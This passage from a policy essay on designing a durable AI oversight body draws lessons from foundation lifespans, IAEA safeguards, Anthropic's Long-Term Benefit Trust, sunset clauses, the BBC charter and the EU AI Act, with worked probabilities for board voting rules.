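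The researchers also interviewed 31 trustees and chief executives at 29 foundations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Life Spans* adds that where the donor had died, 91% of the limited-life foundations rated adherence to the donor's intent as very important. This fits Olin's reasoning, but it measures what trustees say they value, and nobody checked their grants against the donor's instructions. The percentage also comes from a small group, because the sample included only 70 limited-life foundations and not all of their donors had died.

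Other surveys suggest that limited life is becoming more popular. Lausanne Movement's *New Family Foundations Are Less Focused on Regional Giving, Study Finds* reports a survey in which 19% of family foundations started after 2010 had set a closing date, compared with 3% of those started before 1970. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (2020) found that nearly half of the organisations in its survey that dated from the 2010s had begun with a time limit, compared with about 20% of those from the 1980s, although about 70% of all foundations were still permanent.

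Part of this rise may appear only because the survey leaves out foundations that have already closed. Suppose that in every decade one new foundation in five plans to close after 25 years. A survey taken in 2020 would find all of these among the foundations started in the 2010s, but none among those started in the 1980s, because they would already have closed. The share would seem to rise from zero to 20% even though donors' habits hadn't changed. In practice, the time limit often starts at the founder's death, which weakens the effect. Some of the increase is probably real, but a survey of working foundations can't measure how much.

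Low response makes the problem worse, because trustees who had lost interest in their foundation were presumably less likely to answer the survey. The Foundation Center approached more than 5,800 active family foundations in 2008 and heard from 1,074, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *Family Foundations Consider Their Options*. Most family foundations are also too young to provide much evidence about long-lived ones. About nine in ten of the roughly 40,000 known at the time had started since 1980, according to Atlantic Philanthropies' *More Than a Third of Family Foundations Uncertain About Lifespan*.

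The same bias affects the histories. Carnegie, Rockefeller and Ford are famous partly because their foundations began with enormous fortunes, which can sustain an institution through decades of poor decisions. Small foundations with equally flexible terms may have wasted their money and closed unrecorded. A fair test would need a list of every foundation created in some early year, with its instructions and what became of it, and none of these surveys provides one. Franklin's funds are unusually good evidence because two cities received the same sum under the same rules. One city neglected the lending, while the other failed to collect what borrowers owed. This suggests that precise instructions don't protect a purpose when nobody checks the people who carry them out.

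Even a complete list of foundations would be an imperfect guide for the Licensing Board. Almost everyone who deals with a foundation wants it to have plenty of money and to keep giving it away. Applicants may flatter the trustees or nudge them towards fashionable causes, but no library or university gains from a weak Carnegie Corporation, whereas a developer could gain billions from a weak Board. If the Board's statute told members to use their own judgment, as Carnegie advised his trustees to do, developers would have good reason to spend heavily on influencing the members' decisions and the choice of who became a member.

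## Adapting without amendment: the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a closer precedent than any foundation is for a body that the people it oversees would like to weaken. Its inspectors check that governments aren't turning civilian nuclear material into weapons, and they can now examine far more than they could in 1961. Member states have amended the agency's founding treaty three times, but only to change who sits on its Board of Governors. The inspectors' new powers all came from reinterpreting existing texts or from additional agreements.

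The treaty, called the Statute, came into force in 1957. Article II, in the text published by the IAEA, gives the agency two duties. It must "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, so far as it can, that any help it gives, requests or supervises is not used for military purposes. The second duty did not cover a country that built its own reactors without the agency.

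### Inspection by invitation

Most of the agency's inspections now rest on a late addition to the Statute, a clause that lets a state invite safeguards (the agency's system of inspections and material accounts) on its own plants. David Fischer, a former senior official, recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that the United States got Thailand's delegation to propose the clause at the 1956 conference. He and most of his colleagues thought it was naive, because they doubted that any nation in its right mind would "inflict safeguards upon itself."

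Joining the agency doesn't commit a state to safeguards. The state has to consent to them, usually by signing a safeguards agreement, as the agency lawyer Laura Rockwood explained in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (2013). The Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" only where a state has accepted safeguards, and only as far as their checks require.

The first safeguards system, in 1961, gave inspectors much less authority than the Statute allowed. It covered only research reactors of up to 100 megawatts. The director general had to obtain a government's formal consent to each inspector, although the Statute required only consultation, and had to ask informally first to spare the government the embarrassment of refusing formally. Inspectors gave at least a week's notice of a routine visit and travelled by routes the government chose.

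The Soviet Union had opposed this system but began to support safeguards in 1963. By 1968 the Board had extended them to reactors of every size, to plants that make fuel and to reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. Inspectors could now enter the larger plants at any time. But each agreement covered only listed items, such as an imported reactor and the plutonium made in it, and a state could run an unlisted plant next door without inspection. Most states that signed these agreements did so because a supplier required it.

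These agreements banned the use of listed items for "any military purpose", and some governments thought this still allowed peaceful nuclear explosions, for example to dig canals. In 1974, the year India tested a device it called peaceful, the Board accepted the director general's view that the ban covered every nuclear explosive, because nobody could technically distinguish a peaceful one from a weapon. A few states recorded reservations. The Board had interpreted the words according to their purpose. From 1975 it had this interpretation written into every such agreement, so later officials didn't have to defend it.

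### From listed items to whole countries

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and requires every other party to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The agency applies these safeguards under the Thai clause, which was written for states that requested safeguards voluntarily and is now used for states that the NPT obliges to accept them.

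A committee open to all the agency's members negotiated the terms of these "comprehensive" agreements in the early 1970s. Industrial countries without nuclear weapons realised that inspectors would now visit them too, and pressed for limits. The agreements gave inspectors a view of all the material a country declared, but made routine visits less frequent and restricted them to "strategic points" and tasks agreed in advance. Inspectors could ask for special inspections elsewhere but hardly ever did.

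Fischer thought the new terms encouraged what he called "mufomania", an obsession with "material unaccounted for" in plants the agency already knew about. Officials had speculated since the 1960s that a country might build a secret plant, but they considered finding one a job for intelligence services. They had begun to treat accounting for material as the agency's purpose, much like the clerks Merton described.

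### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, and inspectors visited the plants it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights, and they uncovered a secret weapons programme. A history by one of those inspectors, published by exportcontrols.info, reports that Iraq's enrichment plants were expected to produce large amounts of weapons-usable uranium by the mid-1990s. This failure was obsolescence rather than drift, because the agency had followed its agreements as everyone then applied them.

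The Board began with the agreements it already had, so no state needed to sign a new treaty. In February 1992 it affirmed that inspectors could check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct, which meant looking for material the country had left out. It also reinterpreted a rule that governments must supply a new plant's design "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives. In practice that had meant 180 days before, but the Board now took it to mean as soon as a government decides to build.

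The ruling on completeness is still disputed. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) calls it revisionist, on the ground that states and officials had shared a narrower understanding for two decades, and says many states remain unpersuaded. An article carried by the Rising Powers Initiative defends the agency's authority and criticizes some governments for using a later debate to question it. Fischer's recollection supports both sides. He denied that the agreements had ever confined inspectors to declared material, but conceded that in practice inspections had been confined to declared plants. Twenty years of that practice gave the objectors real evidence, but the Board seems to have had the better argument, because the NPT requires safeguards on all material in peaceful use, and a government could hardly escape that requirement by failing to declare some of it.

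The agency's staff then drew up further measures and in 1995 divided them into two groups. The Board let them go ahead with the measures they thought existing agreements already allowed, such as wiping surfaces during an inspection and testing the dust for traces of undeclared nuclear work. The other measures needed new legal authority, and a committee of member states turned them into the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997.

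A state that adopts the Protocol must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research and manufacturing. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take samples outside declared locations. But the Protocol binds a state only if its government separately agrees to it.

The Licensing Board could publish two lists of the same kind. Suppose developers start training many small models and merging them to stay under the threshold. The Board might announce that it will count merged models as a single run, which its statute arguably already allows, and ask the legislature for power to test finished models, which the statute plainly doesn't give it. Publishing both lists together would let critics see which measures officials believe the statute already allows and challenge any they think are on the wrong list.

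### Layering, conversion and an amendment still waiting

The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen named these ways of changing an institution in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010). In layering, people add new rules to the old ones. In conversion, they put the old rules to new uses. Mahoney and Thelen expect layering where opponents can block any change to the old rules and the wording leaves little room for interpretation. They think conversion is more likely where opponents are weaker and the wording is looser. Confusingly, they use "drift" for rules that stay the same while the world changes, which is closer to obsolescence.

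The agency's history fits this fairly well. It could plausibly read an agreement covering all of a country's material as allowing it to check that the country's declaration was complete. But nobody could read "strategic points" as a right to enter any building, so wider access required a new document.

| Change | Type | Who had to agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai clause used for NPT safeguards, 1970s | Conversion, with a new treaty layered on the Statute | Each state that joined the NPT | Now the basis of most inspections |
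| Declarations must be complete, 1992 | Conversion, or the original meaning, depending on who is asked | The Board | Immediate, but disputed |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Layering | The Board, then each state | In force for 144 states by June 2025 |
| Article VI, 1999 | Formal amendment | Two-thirds of the General Conference's votes, then two-thirds of all members | Not in force |

The amendment to Article VI, which governs the Board's membership, would enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, approved it on 1 October 1999. According to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025), 68 members had accepted it by June 2025, out of the 120 then needed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* has since added Niger and Senegal, bringing the total to 70.

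Forty-one of the first 68 acceptances came by the end of 2004. At the pace since then, the 50 still needed would take nearly forty more years. The United States, Russia, China and India are not on the agency's list of acceptances. The target also rises as the agency grows, since every three new members add two to the number required.

Few governments have a strong reason to hurry over eight extra Board seats, so an urgent amendment would probably move faster than this one. Still, the Board settled the scope of safeguards in a single month in 1992, while the amendment to add seats has taken 27 years so far.

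Adaptation was also easier because the Statute contains few technical details. It sets no size threshold for the reactors that need inspection. Its definition of the materials used in weapons includes any others the Board may "from time to time determine", so the Board can vote to add a new material if it becomes dangerous. A drafter could define a covered AI training run in the same way.

### Uneven coverage and dependence on consent

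Each state chooses which layers to accept, so inspectors have different rights in different countries. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in June 2025, but only 144 of them had the Protocol. Argentina and Brazil declined it for more than two decades, arguing that they already inspect each other.

The difference affects what the agency can conclude. According to the IAEA, it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 but could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For another 61 that had the Protocol, it could vouch only for declared material, 33 years after Iraq had shown why that wasn't enough.

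Layers can also weaken oversight. In the 1970s the agency offered countries with little or no nuclear material a protocol that suspended most of their duties, including the initial report of what material they had. Rockwood writes that the agency's Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and tightened the terms. But countries that already had the old version had to agree to replace it, and about thirty still hadn't some fifteen years later. An exemption granted by agreement is hard to withdraw, so the Licensing Board would do better to give its exemptions an expiry date.

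Formal consent isn't enough if a government later stops cooperating. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, partly for failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material at undeclared sites, according to a later resolution (IAEA, 2026). Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

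The agency can't force a state to admit inspectors, but it can report a breach to the Security Council and say what it doesn't know. In January 2026 it warned Iran that without declarations and access it would be unable to conclude that no material had been diverted (IAEA 2026). A Licensing Board could use this modest but useful power too, by publishing a yearly list of developers for which it can't give an assurance, so that no one mistakes its silence for approval.

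Leaving Article II unchanged has also had a drawback, because a government that dislikes inspections can quote the agency's original purpose against them. On the Statute's anniversary in July 2026, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained that the agency's "hyperfocus on safeguards" had led it to neglect promoting nuclear energy. Iran has an obvious interest in weaker safeguards, and the growth of inspections isn't drift, because member states built them up through open, recorded decisions. But the Statute does put promotion first, and member states never changed that wording when they changed what the agency mainly does.

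### What AI proposals borrow

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the IAEA's safeguards the most frequently cited model for international AI governance. Some proposals would copy the whole arrangement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the NPT and the IAEA together as a precedent, with a treaty to set commitments and inspectors to check them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a plan by Robinson for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency under the United Nations. The plan would begin with talks between the United States and China, and the agency would start work by 2028. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows only a technique, using an IAEA framework as a starting point for breaking verification into smaller goals.

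UN Secretary-General António Guterres has borrowed less from the IAEA. In November 2026 he called for a global framework with credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about accidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that people trust nuclear energy, aviation and medicine because their makers were held to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). That argument supports accountability in general and doesn't require an AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

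He also said that the ability to govern AI must evolve "just as quickly as the technology itself" (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)). The IAEA has never adapted that quickly. After the discovery in Iraq, it took six years to approve a Protocol, which each state then had to adopt.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the process of training an AI model is tangible, even if the finished model isn't. This is a reply to critics of the analogy, who often say that AI is software, which inspectors can't weigh or seal. The paper estimates that, if trends continue, the largest training runs in 2030 will be 10,000 times the size of the one that produced GPT-4, a model from 2023, and will draw five gigawatts of power. Inspectors could certainly find a site like that. But the reply works only for the newest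 models, because the computing power needed to train a given model falls quickly, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. If training efficiency keeps tripling every year, a model that needed such a run in 2030 could be trained with a GPT-4-sized run less than nine years later.

Inspectors could instead test what models can do, but that is harder than counting. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that checking capabilities, unlike checking physical material, requires inspectors as capable as the people they inspect. An AI agency would therefore have to compete with developers for staff, whereas the IAEA has mostly not had to compete with bomb designers. Hiring from the developers would also risk capture.

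Governments also agree less about the danger of AI than about that of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the objection that AI has produced no shared shock like the bombing of Hiroshima. Supporters hope independent tests of models can supply evidence of danger instead. The IAEA's record is only partly encouraging, because its member states knew for decades that secret nuclear plants were possible and did little until inspectors found one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) looks at several verification regimes and cites work concluding that no single precedent fits AI.

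The nuclear bargain, in which states accepted inspectors partly to get reactors and fuel, may be the hardest part to reproduce. An AI agency might offer computing power, and participants at the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. That could bring in countries with few chips of their own, but the United States and China have little need for it.

The NPT also doesn't require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. They volunteer some civilian plants, and can withdraw them by notifying the agency. An AI treaty built on the same terms would exempt the United States and China, which train most frontier models, while sending inspectors to countries that train few. The draft by Scher and colleagues applies its limits to both countries from the start, but this works only if both governments are willing to give up an exemption that the nuclear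 powers kept for themselves.

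## Who may change the purpose, and when it should expire

An amendment to the IAEA's Statute has been waiting since 1999 for enough members to accept it, while the agency's Board could settle the scope of inspections in a month because it needed nobody else's consent. The drafters of an AI oversight body have to decide how it can be changed before anyone knows what changes it will need. They must decide who may propose a change, who must consent, and how large a majority it takes. They must also decide whether the purpose should be harder to change than the means of pursuing it, and whether the body continues if nobody votes to keep it.

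### What a larger majority buys

Suppose the Licensing Board has five members who can change its rules by vote. Each member backs a sound change with probability 0.8 and a harmful one with probability 0.3, and makes up her mind independently of the others. If three votes are enough, the chance that a sound change passes is the chance of getting three, four or five votes:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

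Replacing 0.8 with 0.3 and 0.2 with 0.7 in the same sum gives a 0.16 chance that a harmful change passes. That might be tolerable for a single vote, but if the members face one harmful proposal a year for 30 years, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.16)³⁰, or over 99%.

| Votes needed | Sound change passes | Harmful change passes | At least one harmful change passes in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
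| 3 of 5 | 94% | 16% | Over 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 3% | 61% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.2% | 7% |

Requiring unanimity blocks two out of three sound changes, even though it looks like the safest rule. If a sound proposal can be reintroduced each year, it will pass on the third attempt on average, two years late. If training efficiency triples every year, the threshold it was meant to update will by then be out of date by a further factor of nine. The real delay would probably be longer, because a member who refused once is likely to refuse again.

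The best majority to require depends on how much damage a harmful change does compared with blocking a sound one. Raising the requirement from three votes to four stops 13 more of every 100 harmful changes, but also 20 more of every 100 sound ones. If harmful and sound proposals are equally common, the fourth vote is worth requiring once a harmful change does about one and a half times as much damage as blocking a sound one. Going from four votes to five stops only 3 more of every 100 harmful changes and 41 more of every 100 sound ones, so unanimity makes sense only if a harmful change is more than fourteen times as bad.

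Who may propose changes, and how often, also matters. If developers could put five harmful proposals a year to a Board that needs four votes to approve a change, the chance that at least one passed within 30 years would rise from 61% to 99%. If they could make only one every three years, it would fall to 27%. Founders might limit how often outsiders can propose changes but let the Board's staff and the legislature do so at any time. They shouldn't rely on the staff alone, because staff are unlikely to propose anything that would make their own jobs unnecessary.

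### Separate rules for the object and the means

These figures support making the purpose harder to change than the means. If the members set the licensing threshold badly, they can usually correct it the next year. Any fixed threshold also goes out of date, so many proposals to change it will be sound. Three or four of the five votes should be enough to change it. But if the members replaced "prevent catastrophic harm" with "support the AI industry", they would probably appoint staff and successors who liked the new wording, and the old purpose might never come back. Changing the purpose should therefore need all five votes and the legislature's consent.

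Members who want to avoid the stricter rule can call a change of object a change of means. They could also leave the object alone and raise the threshold to 10⁴⁰ operations, so that nobody ever needed a licence. The statute should therefore list which terms count as means, and could make it harder to loosen a rule than to tighten one. American law on household appliances goes further: the energy department may tighten an efficiency standard but not weaken it. This makes an overly strict standard very hard to undo. A milder version would require three votes to lower the Board's threshold and four to raise it.

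### When members think alike

The calculation holds only if the five members judge independently, which real boards rarely do. They read the same staff briefing, may come from the same few firms, and were often appointed by the same minister. Suppose that they share one judgement on one proposal in five and vote independently on the rest. Each member still backs 30% of harmful changes, but a harmful change now wins all five votes with probability 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.0024, or about 6%, which is 25 times as often as before. Over 30 years, the chance that at least one gets through a unanimity rule rises from 7% to 85%. If four votes are enough, it rises from 61% to 93%.

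Requiring more votes from people who think alike therefore adds little protection. A second decision at a different time can do more. If a change needs four votes in each of two years, and the members judge it afresh the second time, 54% of sound changes and about 0.1% of harmful ones pass, both better than under unanimity. The risk of a harmful change passing within 30 years is about 3% if members vote independently, and 19% if they share a judgement one time in five.

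But five people with the same briefing will probably repeat their first vote, so something has to change before the second. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with a general election between the votes. The Board's statute could require the members to publish the evidence for a change and wait until at least two of them have left before voting again. It could also require consent from a second body whose members somebody else appoints.

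### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic had to make these choices for a trust that oversees the company. Anthropic says the trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in its 2021 investment documents, and that it spent the next two years having lawyers and scholars look for weaknesses in the design. The trust has the same purpose as the company, so trustees who put safety above everything else would arguably be departing from it, because they also owe some weight to stockholders' returns.

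The trustees' main power, to elect and remove directors, comes from a single Class T share, which has no claim on profits and no expiry date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). In 2023 they could choose one of five directors, and they can now choose four of seven. One of those four seats needs an additional approval, so the trustees can fill only three on their own (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

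*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. According to loops, the company must notify them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as able to block important decisions. A right to notice is weaker than a power to block, because trustees who dislike a plan have to rely on the directors they chose to stop it, or replace those directors.

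An empty seat can weaken this power without any amendment. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. As loops points out, the vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. The trustees went more than four months without the board majority they were entitled to. Founders can guard against this by setting a deadline for filling a vacancy and naming someone to fill it if the deadline passes.

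### Trustees who choose their successors

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, who have since chosen their own successors by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, which Zinner reports they can renew without limit. According to Morley and colleagues, they must consult the company's directors and chief executive before making an appointment. They also notify a board committee, which KSL reports includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

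Morley and colleagues say the one-year terms are meant to let trustees re-evaluate one another frequently. But short terms also make a dissenter easy to remove, because her colleagues can wait a few months and decline to reappoint her.

Of the first five trustees, only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving in October 2026. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research organisation he ran. Paul Christiano, who had founded a centre for alignment research, left in April 2024 to join the American AI Safety Institute. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson have also left. The other trustees are now Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist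 Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

The fifth seat is empty because of the most awkward departure, that of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had become a trustee. In August he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn. Trustees hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) stated when Bernanke joined, but a senior job there can be just as tempting. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar softened his judgement to get the job, but a rule that trustees must wait two years before working for the company would protect future trustees from that suspicion.

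The list also shows that the kind of person appointed has changed, which can be a sign of drift. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Unlike Christiano, none of the present four has made a career in AI safety. The company could fairly reply that its purpose covers economic disruption and war as well as misaligned AI, and that Bernanke has managed a real crisis. Still, if the trustees have to judge whether a new model is safe enough to release, they will depend on advisers, some of them probably from Anthropic.

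### Who can overrule the trustees

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to make a change that could materially alter the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the company's stockholders could agree to it.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree to it, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the directors.
- A supermajority of stockholders could impose it without the trustees' consent.

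The time limit on the directors' route makes sense because afterwards the trustees would be asking directors they had largely chosen. If its terms stayed the same, that route had closed by February 2026, when Zinner says the trust had the right to elect four directors. The supermajority needed to overrule the trustees would grow over time, but the company didn't publish how large it would be.

Observers then disagreed about whether anyone could overrule the trust. On 7 October 2026, loops reported that the company's charter gave other shareholders no way to overrule it. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The company made the agreement public on 26 October by filing it with American regulators as an exhibit to the prospectus, along with an agreement with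 the founders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the two agreements as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2.

The filing also changed who holds the votes. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* had reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve a special class of stock for its founders.

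| Share class | Holder | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects four of seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect the other three directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| A | The public and other ordinary holders | 49.9% of the general vote between them |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

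Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The new share classes fit that reading, since Popular AI describes the employees' stock as voting on "specified protections", which would include a power to approve changes to the trust. So the power to overrule the trust, which belonged to a supermajority of stockholders in 2023, now appears to belong to the founders and employees acting together. The founders can't do it alone, and the public shareholders have almost no say because the founders can outvote all of them combined.

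A majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote the founders' share, so if only three remain, two people could control more than half of the general vote in one of the world's most valuable companies. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears once there have been fewer than three remaining founders for 90 days.

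KSL reports that once the founders' share has gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's failure. If the Class T share disappears or passes to someone without a duty to the mission, the directors must still follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. That protects the wording of the purpose, but nobody would have the trustees' job of choosing directors who take it seriously.

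### The case for an override, and the case against it

Anthropic originally argued that the trust needed an override because it was an experiment, and it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try". It planned to make the trust harder to overrule as people gained experience with it and as the technology grew more dangerous. The argument for an override is a good one, because Turgot's complaint that supervisors need supervising applies to trustees too. Trustees who choose their own successors answer to no electorate, and a few bad appointments could leave the board of a powerful AI company in the hands of people who were foolish or who served a rival.

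The weakness is in who can overrule the trustees. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the rest would still be worth about $4 billion. Trustees matter most when safety would cost the company a great deal of money, and the people able to overrule them would then have a large financial stake in doing so.

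Requiring the employees' agreement helps only if they judge for themselves. Many of them presumably joined because of the company's mission, and Rijo reports that they lose their voting stock if they leave for a rival. But they also work for the founders. In November 2023, after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Founders and staff who react to a crisis in the same way are much like the Licensing Board's members when they all share the same judgement.

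The critics' case has weak points too. Their complaint about secrecy was justified for three years, but the company has now filed the agreement. The new structure may also protect the trust better than the old one, because outside investors, who care more about returns than the founders do, could have been part of the 2023 supermajority. The override doesn't prove that the trustees are powerless. To use it, the founders would have to win over the employees in a dispute that would be hard to keep quiet, and the dispute would damage the reputation of a company that advertises its commitment to safety.

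An override can influence trustees even if nobody ever uses it, because they may avoid any decision that would provoke it. Outsiders can't easily tell trustees who agree with the company from trustees who are afraid of being overruled. A better rule would separate the power to correct the trustees from financial interests. It could require a court or some other body without a stake to approve any change that the trustees oppose, after a public notice period in which both sides give their reasons.

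Anthropic should also publish every amendment in a form people can follow. Meta's Oversight Board (2023), which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, did this when it changed its trust agreement. It listed each changed clause and attached the full new text.

### Sunset clauses and what they remove

Anthropic's trust continues unless somebody acts to end it, whereas a sunset clause would end it unless somebody acted to renew it. Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years, and Rosenwald set a closing date for his own foundation. American legislatures have tried the idea on regulators, starting with Colorado, which passed the first general sunset law in 1976. Dozens of states followed within a few years. Reformers hoped that reviews would force agencies to prove their worth or close, but the reviews took up a great deal of legislators' time, and the agencies they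 closed were mostly minor boards. Several states later repealed or suspended their laws.

Texas kept its law, which closes most state agencies unless the legislature votes to renew them every 12 years. In 2017 this nearly closed the board that licenses the state's doctors, though nobody thought Texas should stop licensing them. The lieutenant governor held back the renewal bill to force a special session on other matters, including a bill about which public toilets transgender people could use.

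A federal programme that inspected high-risk chemical plants' defences against terrorists is a closer precedent for the Licensing Board. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew it. One senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the inspectors' authority expired. Two years later Congress had still not restored it, although the chemicals were as dangerous as before.

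Powers with strong defenders tend to outlast their expiry dates. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Renewal under a sunset clause depends mainly on how many determined supporters and opponents a body has, which is poor evidence of whether the body is still needed. An AI oversight body would probably struggle to get renewed, because it benefits a large public that pays little attention to it and burdens a few rich companies.

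Frequent renewals increase the risk. If the Licensing Board has a 90% chance of winning each renewal and needs one every five years, it must win six to last beyond its thirtieth year, and its chance of doing so is 53%. With a ten-year term it needs three wins, and the chance rises to 73%.

### The BBC's renewable charter

The BBC has survived regular expiry since 1927, working under a series of royal charters that have mostly lasted about ten years each. Ministers draft each new charter, and Parliament debates it but doesn't pass it as a law.

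Governments have used charter renewals to make large changes to how the BBC is governed. The charter that began in 2007 replaced the BBC's governors with a separate BBC Trust. The next one, in 2017, abolished the Trust, created a single board and made the communications regulator, Ofcom, responsible for outside supervision. Both kept the aim of informing, educating and entertaining the public. The 2017 charter also provides for a mid-term review of governance and regulation but excludes the BBC's mission and public purposes, so officials can fix problems with governance without reopening the debate about what the BBC is for.

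Renewal also gives ministers leverage over the BBC. In July 2015, days before the government opened its review of the old charter, the BBC agreed to take over the cost of free television licences for people over 75, which would exceed £700 million a year. A broadcaster can survive a bad bargain like this, but an AI regulator that had to please ministers shortly before each renewal might go easy on a company they favoured. The government gave the 2017 charter eleven years, until the end of 2027, partly to keep the next renewal away from a general election. The Board's founders could also time renewals to avoid elections, and require the legislature to decide at least two years before the Board's powers ran out.

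### Review duties and automatic updates

Founders can instead require regular reviews of the body while it continues to work. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to review the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. By August 2029, and every four years after that, the Commission must also evaluate the whole law and report to the European Parliament and the Council, where member governments vote.

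The Act also makes some parts easier to change than others. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties for its developer. The Commission must update that threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary. The new threshold takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, so legislators can't block an update by doing nothing. The Commission's power to make these updates lasts five years and renews automatically unless either body opposes it. To add or remove a banned practice, by contrast, the Parliament and the Council must pass a new law.

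A duty to review doesn't force anyone to act on the findings, and reviewers may be judging their own work. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic assesses its progress towards five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety. It plans to publish a report like this every year. The trustees contribute a closing commentary. Publishing the report is better than publishing nothing, but the company chose the goals and wrote the assessment, and experts told the Associated Press that the company's structure leaves it wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. The review would be a better check if the trustees chose the measures in advance and wrote the assessment themselves.

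The Licensing Board's founders could attach the expiry date to the threshold instead of to the Board. The statute could cut the threshold to a third of its previous level every year unless four members vote for a different figure and publish their reasons. The rule would then roughly keep pace with the technology even if the Board did nothing. Developers would lose most from the automatic cuts, so they would have good reason to bring the Board evidence for a better figure, whereas under an ordinary sunset clause they would gain by delaying the vote.

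The cuts couldn't go on forever, because nearly everyone with a good chip would eventually need a licence. The statute could stop them after five years, at about 4 × 10²³, and require the legislature to vote on what comes next. If the legislature failed to vote, the last figure would remain in force and the Board would keep its powers.

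## Who can enforce the purpose

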